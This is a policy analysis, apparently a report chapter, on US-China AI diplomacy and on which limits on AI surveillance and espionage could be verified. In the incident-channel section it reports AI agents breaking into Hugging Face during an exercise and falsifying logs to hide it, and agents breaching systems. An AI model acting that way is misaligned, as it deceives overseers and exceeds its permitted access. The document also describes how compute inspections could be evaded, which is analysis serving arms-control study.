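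A day has 86,400 seconds, so the system must perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. That takes about 770 chips, which would cost around $25 million at 2025 prices.

According to Baker and colleagues, leading AI developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, and the numbers were growing. The table varies only the assumed amount of text and compares the result with a cluster of 100,000 chips.

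| Tokens the model reads per person per day | Chips needed | Share of a 100,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.008 percent |
| 1,000 | 770 | 0.8 percent |
| 10,000 | 7,700 | 7.7 percent |

The top row is realistic if a simple keyword filter discards 99 percent of the text before it reaches the model. Eight chips would be half the number that MIRI's draft leaves undeclared. Even 800 would be fewer than the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor. The work is also easy to divide, because the model can process each person's messages separately. If 800 chips were split evenly among separate systems in mainland China's 31 provinces and equivalent regions, each system would have about 26. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of that size to be hard to find.

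The draft would require owners to declare a cluster of 800 chips, but it would not stop them from using it to read messages. The system would perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 50 days, the most the draft allows for training a model, but that limit would not matter here because the draft permits inference on existing models. The police would not have to train a model from scratch, since developers have published many of about this size. Adapting one with a billion tokens of examples would take about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, on the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is less than 1 percent of the level at which the draft requires approval.

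Video is the main exception. If the same model examined one frame a second from a million cameras, at 250 tokens a frame, it would need about 17,000 chips, which would be much harder to hide. A cap on total chips could limit this kind of surveillance if it were tight enough to make the police compete with other users for chips. But ordinary face matching uses much smaller models, and some cameras do part of the processing themselves.

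### What closer checks would expose

Counting chips could reveal a country's total computing capacity and help inspectors look for large training runs, but it would not show whose messages a cluster was being used to read, or why.

The least intrusive checks on how owners use their chips would not reveal surveillance either. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training moves a lot of data between groups, while a model reading text moves very little, so slow connections prevent training but still allow the model to read. Power measurements may also help to distinguish training from inference (running a trained model), but Baker and colleagues consider this distinction too coarse to enforce rules against particular uses. For example, a model reading private messages for the police might look much like one answering customers' complaints.

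To tell these apart, inspectors would need the model's instructions and some of the text it had processed. An instruction to flag anyone planning a protest would be strong evidence. But the text would consist of private messages, and if the system were used for espionage, giving inspectors this access would seriously harm the state's security.

A guarded computer could act as the kind of filter Daley proposes, releasing only a yes or no. This might work for a narrow domestic rule, such as a ban on sorting people by ethnicity, if both governments could agree on the test. For espionage, even a one-word answer could reveal too much. If inspectors asked whether a Chinese system had read American officials' email, a "yes" would prompt Washington to look for the break-in. The police could also do the sensitive step outside the declared model, for example by using the model only to summarise messages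 and an ordinary database on ordinary processors to match the summaries to a watchlist.

MIRI's draft would give foreign inspectors less access to facilities that matter to national security, where much of this happens, and notes that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of their data centres at all. This compromise is sensible in a treaty about training, provided inspectors can still rule out a large training run, but in a treaty about surveillance it would exempt much of what the two states most wanted to check. Scher and Thiergart call monitoring all inference difficult even for safety purposes, where the developer may have little reason to hide what users ask.

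### The nuclear analogy

Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study, argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the nuclear precedent was encouraging. He found that the strongest inspection systems for non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans had no known major failures, though weaker earlier systems had missed serious violations. With preparation, he wrote, the foreseeable problems of checking AI training would be no harder than those nuclear negotiators had managed. For example, a government might not want to reveal where its data centres are, but Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were.

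The preparation Baker had in mind is demanding. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later. Baker also thought states were less willing to accept such burdens for AI than for nuclear weapons. He was optimistic only about verifying limits on training that needs industrial numbers of specialised chips, and the experiments of 2026 suggest that much of the engineering remains to be done.

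Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control do not fit AI, which they see as a general industrial capability. The same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They expect China to sign a treaty and cheat while American companies obey, and they want the United States to deny China chips and chipmaking tools instead. They say that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing the count-and-cap argument and that they edited it.

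Their point about changing uses is strong and applies fully to surveillance. Their claim that nobody can inspect or cap computing power is less convincing, because the export controls they prefer also require someone to know where the chips are. They cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors accused three men of misrepresenting where servers with restricted Nvidia chips were going. Smuggling of that kind would weaken both a treaty's chip register and an embargo. But a treaty would at least give inspectors access to China's declared sites, which an embargo does not.

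Other critics point to the speed of change and the role of private companies. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work on arms control, but they concede that it may be too early for such control and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows that a nuclear method will not work for AI.

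The comparison fails for surveillance, which can require very few chips. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium, so inspectors who can account for nearly all of a country's stock have done much to rule one out. Training a leading AI model also requires a minimum amount of computing power, at least for now. Reading messages has no minimum large enough to help inspectors, who could account for every large cluster in a country and still miss the eight chips that read its citizens' filtered messages.

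## US-China talks on AI, 2023 to December 2026

Since 2023 the United States and China have promised to hold talks on AI, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These agreements do not require either country to count its chips or admit inspectors, and the two governments have announced no limit on surveillance or espionage.

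### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to government talks on the risks of AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, but did not say which uses they meant. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry.

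The R Street Institute thinks Beijing limited the talks by sending foreign ministry officials who were not technical specialists. That may be right, but White House and State Department officials led the American side, and engineers would have faced the same dispute over export controls. The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls this the most significant advance of the talks and describes it as an agreement not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. The leaders' wording was narrower and covers only the final decision. Either country may still use AI to watch for incoming missiles, look for the other's mobile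 launchers or suggest targets, and a mistake in any of these tasks could lead a human to decide wrongly. The United States had already gone further on its own in 2022 by committing to keep humans involved in the steps that inform a president's decision as well. The Lima promise therefore required nothing new of the United States, and neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

### Trump in Beijing, May 2026

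Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to remove rules that might slow American AI companies. That April, Camp and Bachman noted that his administration had not said whether it would continue the talks. AI was a possible subject when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he put Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in charge of the American side. R Street objected that the Treasury should not be setting technical norms for AI safety.

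The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear arms control, strategic stability usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) traces the new phrase to Beijing, which applied it as much to politics and economics as to the military balance. It also notes that the American account of the summit was mainly about trade.

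Specialists disagreed about what the summit had achieved on AI. A hopeful assessment from Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, was more cautious, citing the "uncertain promise" of the newly announced channels.

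Meanwhile, each government was accusing the other's citizens and companies of spying or denying that its own had done so. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists several American moves from the weeks before the visit. In a memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. If the Chinese government supported such theft to help its own companies, it broke the promise Xi made in 2015. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges that the mayor of Arcadia, California, had acted as an illegal Chinese agent.

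The State Department also imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran attack American forces in the Middle East. Unlike sales of police cameras, these sales of surveillance directly endangered the United States. They gave Washington a military reason to want limits on what Chinese firms sell abroad, but neither government has announced any talks about such sales.

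### Two accounts of the September agreement

American and Chinese officials discussed AI again during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase diplomats often use when they have disagreed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

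Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and, for nuclear weapons, from Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints much of the White House summary. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

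| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
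| Channel | The two countries will establish one for "SI incidents" | The two countries will establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Nuclear arms control | Trump called for talks among the United States, Russia and China | No mention |

The two versions differ on AI mainly in vocabulary. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House announced that both countries had agreed to use his term, but China's list does not use it. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, and by that definition the American wording would cover fewer incidents than the Chinese wording. Trump means AI of any kind, so the difference probably has no effect yet. It could cause problems if officials ever write down what they must report.

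Neither government's description of the dialogue and the channel mentions surveillance or espionage, nor do the rest of China's eight points. The word "risks" could cover both, but nobody on either side has said that it does. China accepted stronger language in 2021, when it joined the other members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, in adopting a recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a member then. The recommendation is voluntary, and there is no sign that it changed how Chinese police work.

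China's list also recorded that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum might be more useful than the AI channel for reconnaissance flights, though China has refused calls under similar earlier arrangements. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit, but cited analysts who thought its working groups could stop disputes from getting worse.

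### What the incident channel might carry

Some commentators compared the AI channel to the Cold War hotline. The hotline carried whatever the two leaders wanted to say, but an incident channel needs a rule about what to report. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

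VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, asked several specialists what the channel could be for. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one use would be responding when an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out many-step tasks by itself) breaks into computers in either country. In a case within one country, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026 and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

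Triolo thinks that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, because neither can warn the other about an incident it does not know about. They would then have to agree on a threshold for warnings and assign technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

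Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has some reason to report an accident, because the other side may otherwise mistake it for an attack and retaliate, but it has no reason to report its own espionage. According to the summary in Dodge and Hochberg, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign against about thirty targets. About four of the break-ins succeeded. Neither China nor the United States would report such a campaign of its own through an incident channel.

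The two kinds of incident can also look alike to the victim. If an agent from an American laboratory copied files from a Chinese ministry, Beijing would want to know whether the laboratory had lost control of it or an intelligence agency had sent it. A government caught spying could claim that its agent had malfunctioned. Washington could try to prove it was an accident by handing over the agent's instructions and logs, but these might show Chinese engineers how the agent got in and what else it could do. Triolo argues that the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

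### Chips and spying before the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted to use the next round to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

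Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule covers chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Earlier controls had focused on chip sales, so Chinese companies could still rent time on chips they could not buy. Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rule, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. It also quoted He Weiwen, a researcher in Beijing, who wanted the United States to take concrete steps to undo the damage.

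The rule may slow Chinese companies that train large AI models, but it should make little difference to police surveillance. A few hundred chips inside China could process an enormous number of messages, and the police are unlikely to send residents' private messages to a rented data centre abroad. The rule also continues a policy that Beijing regards as containment, which makes a bargain over AI harder to reach.

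At the same time, the New York Times reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "groundless" and "a smear". Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that company or national secrets had leaked. Huang had resigned by the time the presidents met, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

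### Bessent's account and Xinhua's

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He added that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions".

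In the Chinese summary, which Global Times took from Xinhua, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The summary does not mention military decisions or say that Trump agreed. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) printed both accounts under a headline that treated Bessent's as settled. The Lima promise had a firmer basis because both governments included it in their official summaries.

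Bessent may have accurately reported something Xi said in private, but his account leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. "Any military decisions" would include a drone choosing which truck to follow, while "major military actions" might mean only the start of a war. On either reading, an army could keep using AI to watch the other side and draw up target lists, as long as a person approved the result. Bessent did not mention any way of checking compliance, and one is hard to imagine, since an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it is still involved.

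Surveillance does not appear in either account. Bessent said the allegations about Huang did not come up in the meeting. Neither he nor Xinhua described a separate session of the AI dialogue, so it is uncertain whether the round promised for November took place. The two presidents are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Decisions on tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce seem likely to be left to that meeting, according to AsiaOne.

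### Whether to go further

Advocates of binding limits on AI argue that a company or government that fears losing the lead may skip safety work, and that talking will not remove the fear. In 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders signed an open letter asking for a pause in training advanced systems while developers agreed on shared safety measures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would legally require a much longer halt. Camp and Bachman use milder language but also worry about an arms race in which developers cut corners.

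The usual objection to a treaty is that it is useless unless each side can see what the other is doing, and much of the technology for that does not exist yet. A more immediate problem is that both governments have resisted limits. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Chinese officials have rejected a slowdown. Supporters of a treaty can answer that leaders have changed their minds before, but both governments would need a reason to prefer a limit, and a shared fear of losing control of AI does not yet seem strong enough to provide one.

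R Street supports talks between the two countries but not a signed agreement. It recommends that they identify shared concerns, set up crisis channels and look for common ground on military AI, which is close to what they did in September and November. It warns that dialogue can lead to commitments that constrain the side that honors them. Its second historical example, after the naval treaty, is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated on a huge scale.

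The Soviet case is good evidence that a ban without inspection will not stop a determined cheat, but weaker evidence that the treaty hurt the United States, which had already given up its germ weapons. R Street's objection also applies to the voluntary norms R Street favours. If the United States kept an informal promise that China ignored, it would be at the same disadvantage as under a treaty, with fewer formal ways to complain. The Cold War hotline was followed within two months by the partial test ban, which each side could check from outside the other's territory, so the hotline did not lead Washington into a bad agreement.

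Dodge and Hochberg go further and call AI arms control a disastrous mistake. They expect China to cheat, and they argue that it is behind in advanced models and chips and would use a slowdown to catch up. They would instead use the West's control of chipmaking to hold China back, and they cite estimates that this control could last another five to ten years.

The fear that China would cheat has some basis, since China seems to have kept its 2015 promise on commercial hacking for only a year or two. The evidence gives less support to the argument that a slowdown would help China catch up. A limit that both sides obeyed would tend to preserve the American lead, and China objects to a freeze on nuclear warheads for the same reason. If Beijing expected a slowdown to help it, it would presumably be asking for one.

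Their alternative would also work only for a limited time. The American atomic monopoly ended years earlier than General Groves had expected. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but he said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own. If the American advantage is temporary, the United States might get better terms by bargaining now. Denying China chips would also do nothing about an accident in an American laboratory.

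Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest result may be close to the most that relations currently allow. According to VOA, he argues that China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits. He still considers the dialogue worthwhile as a confidence-building measure. The Shenzhen meeting supports his view, since it added only an understanding that China has not confirmed. However, relations between rivals sometimes change quickly after a scare. Washington and Moscow, for example, agreed on both the hotline and the partial test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

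Camp and Bachman suggest some steps that would require little trust. The two governments could open official talks on military AI, building on the Lima promise, and bring more engineers into unofficial meetings. They propose a role for Sandia National Laboratories, where they work, so they have an interest in the idea, but Sandia also has long experience with arms-control monitoring. Technical meetings could at least settle what an incident report should contain.

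China's position combines support for human control with opposition to American restrictions. At the Washington summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization to promote the sharing of AI technology. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to set rules that favour China. China can reply, with some justification, that the United States has used its control of chips to set its own rules, and that countries without a chip industry have good reason to want a share of the technology.

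Human control is easy for both governments to endorse because it doesn't require them to give up any system they now have. It would also do little for people under surveillance, since in Xinjiang human officials decided to send people to the camps.

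## Which limits on surveillance the two states could accept and check

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed to draw up an "action plan" for relations between their countries, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The plan could include a few promises about surveillance. A treaty is much less likely, because it would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate and Trump's party had just lost both houses of Congress. CBS News reported that Trump had also said in September that the United States was well ahead in AI and that he was "not looking to open it up". Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

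The table compares six promises the two governments could make without admitting inspectors. The ban on commercial theft repeats the 2015 promise. The wording of the others is illustrative.

| Draft rule | Nearest precedent and its lesson | Signs of a breach | What checking would expose | Who would object | Prospect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state will use AI to break into the other's nuclear command systems, hospitals or power grids. | UN norm of 2015 on critical infrastructure: easy to endorse, hard to enforce | The victim finds an intruder, perhaps years later | Weak points in secret networks, and how the victim found the intruder | Military hackers and intelligence agencies | Fair for hospitals and nuclear command, poor for power grids |
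| Neither state will damage, jam or blind the other's reconnaissance or missile-warning satellites. | ABM Treaty, 1972: protection lasts when both sides need it | The owner loses pictures or signals | How well the interference worked | Commanders planning for a war over Taiwan | Good for warning satellites |
| Neither government will steal trade secrets by computer, or knowingly support such theft, to help its companies. | Obama-Xi promise, 2015: it needs a continuing threat behind it | A company finds the break-in, and a copied product may appear later | The company's losses and investigators' sources | Chinese agencies and firms that use foreign designs | Easy to sign, hard to sustain |
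| Neither government will buy or steal sensitive records on the other's residents in bulk, and each will audit its own data sellers. | Chemical Weapons Convention: companies can report to their own government | Sellers' records, or a theft the victim discovers | Data brokers' customers and agencies' purchases | Intelligence agencies and data brokers | Good for sales, poor for theft |
| Neither state will license phone spyware or mass-identification systems for buyers likely to use them against critics. | Pall Mall code, 2025: a voluntary code misses suppliers who stay out | Infected phones, tenders and leaked contracts | Prices, customers and any hidden access | Exporters and the governments that buy from them | Fair for spyware, poor for cameras |
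| Neither state's police will run live face recognition in public, except for a serious case that a judge has approved. | EU AI Act: even close partners wanted exceptions | Lawsuits and reporting in America, leaks and tenders in China | Watchlists and gaps in camera coverage | Police in both countries and the Chinese Communist Party | Poor |

### Satellites, trade secrets and exports

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to protect the satellites that checked their arms agreements. The United States and China have no such agreements to check, so they would need another reason to protect satellites. One reason is that a government that suddenly loses its missile-warning satellites may think a nuclear attack has begun. The United States depends on these satellites, and China has started to launch its own.

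Reconnaissance satellites are harder to protect by agreement because they also find ships and missile launchers for armed forces to attack. In a war over Taiwan, each side would want to blind the other's satellites. The two governments could protect warning satellites at all times and reconnaissance satellites only in peacetime. But China has been wary of partial rules in space. In December 2022 it voted against a UN resolution that called on governments to give up destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, which 155 states supported. Beijing prefers a treaty against placing weapons in space, which Washington has dismissed as impossible to verify.

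Like the 2015 agreement, a renewed ban on commercial theft would not stop American agencies from doing anything their own rules allow. It would have to deal with distillation, in which a company asks another firm's AI model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The 2015 wording covers confidential business information, and answers sold to any paying customer may not be confidential. If the governments did not agree on whether the ban covers distillation, each could accuse the other of breaking a promise that they interpret differently.

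Phone spyware is a better place to start limiting exports than cameras, because a foreign customer could use it against Chinese or American officials. Researchers can often identify the product by examining an infected phone, so no inspector has to visit the seller. Cameras pose no similar danger to the supplier. Even the EU, which restricts live face recognition by its own police, does not forbid companies to develop or sell the technology, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* points out.

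### Personal data in bulk

Both countries already restrict the personal data that their companies may send abroad. The American rule, the Justice Department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), lists China and five other "countries of concern". According to a Justice Department fact sheet, the rule applies to genetic data on more than 100 Americans, face images or other biometric identifiers on more than 1,000, and precise locations for more than 1,000 devices. The threshold is 10,000 people for health or financial records and 100,000 for identifiers such as social security numbers.

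Above these thresholds, an American company may not sell the data to a Chinese buyer. It may give a Chinese supplier, employee or active investor access only if it meets federal security requirements. Anonymised and encrypted records count too. *DOJ Issues Final Rule*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that supplying AI-generated information could count as a banned sale if the buyer knows the algorithm and can use it to recover the personal identifiers.

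China regulates data exports to every country and reviews them case by case. Under rules from 2024, a company generally needs a government security review before it sends abroad sensitive data on at least 10,000 people in a year, or ordinary personal data on at least a million. It also needs a review to export anything officials class as "important data". Chinese law already allows the government to reciprocate when another country imposes discriminatory data restrictions.

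These laws mainly bind the companies that hold the data. They do not stop a foreign agency from stealing what it cannot buy, and the American rule exempts official US government activities. In a reciprocal agreement, each government would also promise not to buy or steal the other's data. The part about sales is unusual because each state benefits from policing its own sellers even if the other cheats, and it can do so without foreign inspectors.

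The United States has not policed its data sellers strictly. Licata (2026), in *Closing the Front Door*, writes that the programme has "largely remained inert" since the spring of 2025. The administration requested no 2027 funding for it, although the Justice Department had estimated that it needed about $15 million a year. Licata helped to run the programme and wants it funded, but there is good evidence that the trade continues. In disclosures to California for 2025, 33 data brokers reported selling data to or sharing it with "foreign actors", a category that covers governments and companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

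The data is also cheap. In 2023, researchers at Duke University posed as foreign buyers and bought records on nearly 30,000 American service members and 5,000 of their friends and relatives for 12 to 32 cents a record, or about $11,000 at most. In April 2026, US Central Command confirmed that it had received several reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target or watch its personnel in the Gulf.

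American states have tried to fill the gap. By March 2026 they had started more than a dozen lawsuits and investigations that cited data transfers to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Companies Comb China Data Protocols as Regulators Crack Down* (2026).

China would probably want its name off the American list. At Shenzhen, Xi called for closer cooperation on cross-border data flows, as Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026) reports. Washington could offer to relax some rules on Chinese suppliers and staff in return for a promise about data theft. It would then be trading a restriction it can enforce for a promise it can only partly check. A victim can discover that a database was stolen but may never trace a purchase made through a front company in another country. The American rule does require brokers to ban resale to China in their contracts with other foreign buyers.

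### Nuclear command, hospitals and power grids

Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, has proposed that each country promise not to use AI to "interfere" with the other's nuclear command systems. He made the proposal in a response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a paper from an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Two Chinese participants, Sun Chenghao and Xiao Qian, also called for red lines. Sun wanted the major powers to put some military uses of AI "strictly off limits", but neither he nor Xiao endorsed Kahl's pledge by name.

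Both countries have a strong reason to want this rule. A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network may fear losing the ability to retaliate, and may decide to fire while it still can. But each country also has a strong reason to break the rule, because access to the other's network could give it early warning of an attack.

Kahl's word "interfere" would still allow an intruder to enter a network and only read what is there. Intelligence agencies would find that easier to accept, but the danger would remain, because the defender can't tell whether an intruder who is reading today will disable the system tomorrow. A ban on entering the network at all would be clearer but harder to agree on.

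Limiting the ban to intrusions run by AI would make it harder to apply, because the victim would have to show that software, not a person, had chosen the steps. Very fast bursts of varied attempts suggest an AI tool, but an operator could slow the tool down. A ban on intrusion by any means would not require this proof. The two governments would still need to decide how to handle accidents, because an AI agent may enter a network that nobody told it to attack. Kahl suggests agreeing in advance on what counts as accidental or unauthorised disruption.

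Inspection would not help. In *Arms Control Challenges in Strategic Technology Competition*, Ford (2025) points out that if a state reveals an unknown software flaw it was saving for an attack, it will probably be unable to use it, and if it shows an inspector an AI model's parameters, it has in effect handed over the model. Each side would have to rely on searching its own networks for intruders. A government that found one might also prefer to watch silently, because complaining would reveal which of the other side's methods had failed.

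Hospitals have little military value, so both states could promise to leave them alone without giving up much. Power grids have more military value because they also supply bases, ports and arms factories. Since 2023 American officials have said that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American power, water and transport networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that, at a private meeting in December 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If that report is right, China values the access as a means of pressure and would want a lot in return for giving it up. American forces presumably make similar plans to disrupt Chinese networks.

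Both governments accepted the 2015 UN norm against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. An intruder who has not yet damaged anything can claim to comply with it. A new promise about power grids would therefore also have to forbid intrusions that prepare for an attack, which neither military is likely to give up.

### Naming the intruder and responding

A promise to leave certain networks alone works only if the victim can tell who broke in. In late 2026 American officials suspected hackers linked to China of using Artex, an AI tool that automates much of a break-in, against systems connected to several agencies. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* lists the FBI's crime database and the Agriculture Department among the reported targets. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "politically motivated disinformation".

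The use of Artex proves little about who used it. A Chinese researcher released the tool in July, and other developers copied the code before the researcher withdrew it. By early November, investigators had found more than 1,600 of its control consoles exposed on the internet. An FBI alert on 13 November described the tool without blaming China or mentioning the agency breaches.

Twelve days later, Microsoft said more specifically that Salt Typhoon and another Chinese state-backed group had adopted Artex (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft*), but it also found North Korean groups and criminals using it. These findings came from other campaigns, so they do not show who entered the American agencies.

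Private companies will often have the best evidence. A firm like Microsoft can compare attacks on many customers, and it can publish without exposing a government's spies. But it also sells security products, and Beijing will not treat an American company as neutral. Chinese companies have the same problem. The security firm Qihoo 360, for example, has helped prepare reports accusing the NSA of hacking. The two governments could at least agree which records a victim should keep and hand over with a complaint, such as login times and lists of copied files, so that engineers on both sides would be arguing about the same evidence.

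The United States has also suggested asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. A laboratory can close the account of a customer who uses its model for hacking, but it can do little about a model that hackers have downloaded and run on their own machines.

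Even with good evidence, officials must decide how much certainty is enough. Ford, who worked on findings about violations in government, stresses that they rest on human judgement and that officials must decide whether a false alarm or a missed violation would be worse. If the suspected violation concerns nuclear command, a false accusation during a crisis could be dangerous, so officials should first ask privately through a military channel. An accusation of commercial theft can wait for evidence that would stand up in court.

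Retaliating in kind would enforce some of these rules but not others. A state can restrict data sales because the other did, but it should not attack a hospital because one of its own was attacked. For the most serious breaches, the two governments would need other penalties, preferably announced in advance, such as sanctioning the unit responsible or withdrawing a trade concession. Trump said of the recent break-ins, "We spy on China, they spy on us". A president who takes that view of ordinary espionage is unlikely to punish much of it, which is a reason to keep the list of forbidden targets short.

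### Live face recognition by the police

The EU's AI Act suggests how a ban on domestic uses might read. Article 5 prohibits police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls narrow. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping, or to act against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to search for suspects in listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* explains that a judge or an independent authority should approve each use, normally beforehand.

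Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU* reports that the European Parliament had wanted a complete ban. Governments and legislators who already shared a court and a charter of rights agreed on the exceptions to the ban after three days of bargaining.

The ban also has gaps. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) distinguishes live identification from searches of recorded video, which the Act treats more leniently. Freshfields says the ban generally doesn't cover a search made after the person has probably left the scene. Police could therefore film a demonstration and identify the marchers the next day, though they would have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Another clause forbids sorting people by their biometric data to infer race, politics or religion, but the text on the compliance site Prighter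 includes an exemption for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. A US-China rule copied from that clause would not cover the ethnic profiling that has caused the most concern in Xinjiang.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) repeat the 2021 privacy law's condition that cameras in public places be necessary for public security, and require clear signs. They forbid face-recognition equipment in hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets. An organisation that stores facial data on 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days and explain its purpose and methods. The measures do not apply to research or to training algorithms, and other laws can override several of their protections. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, issued the measures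 jointly with the Cyberspace Administration and helps to supervise compliance.

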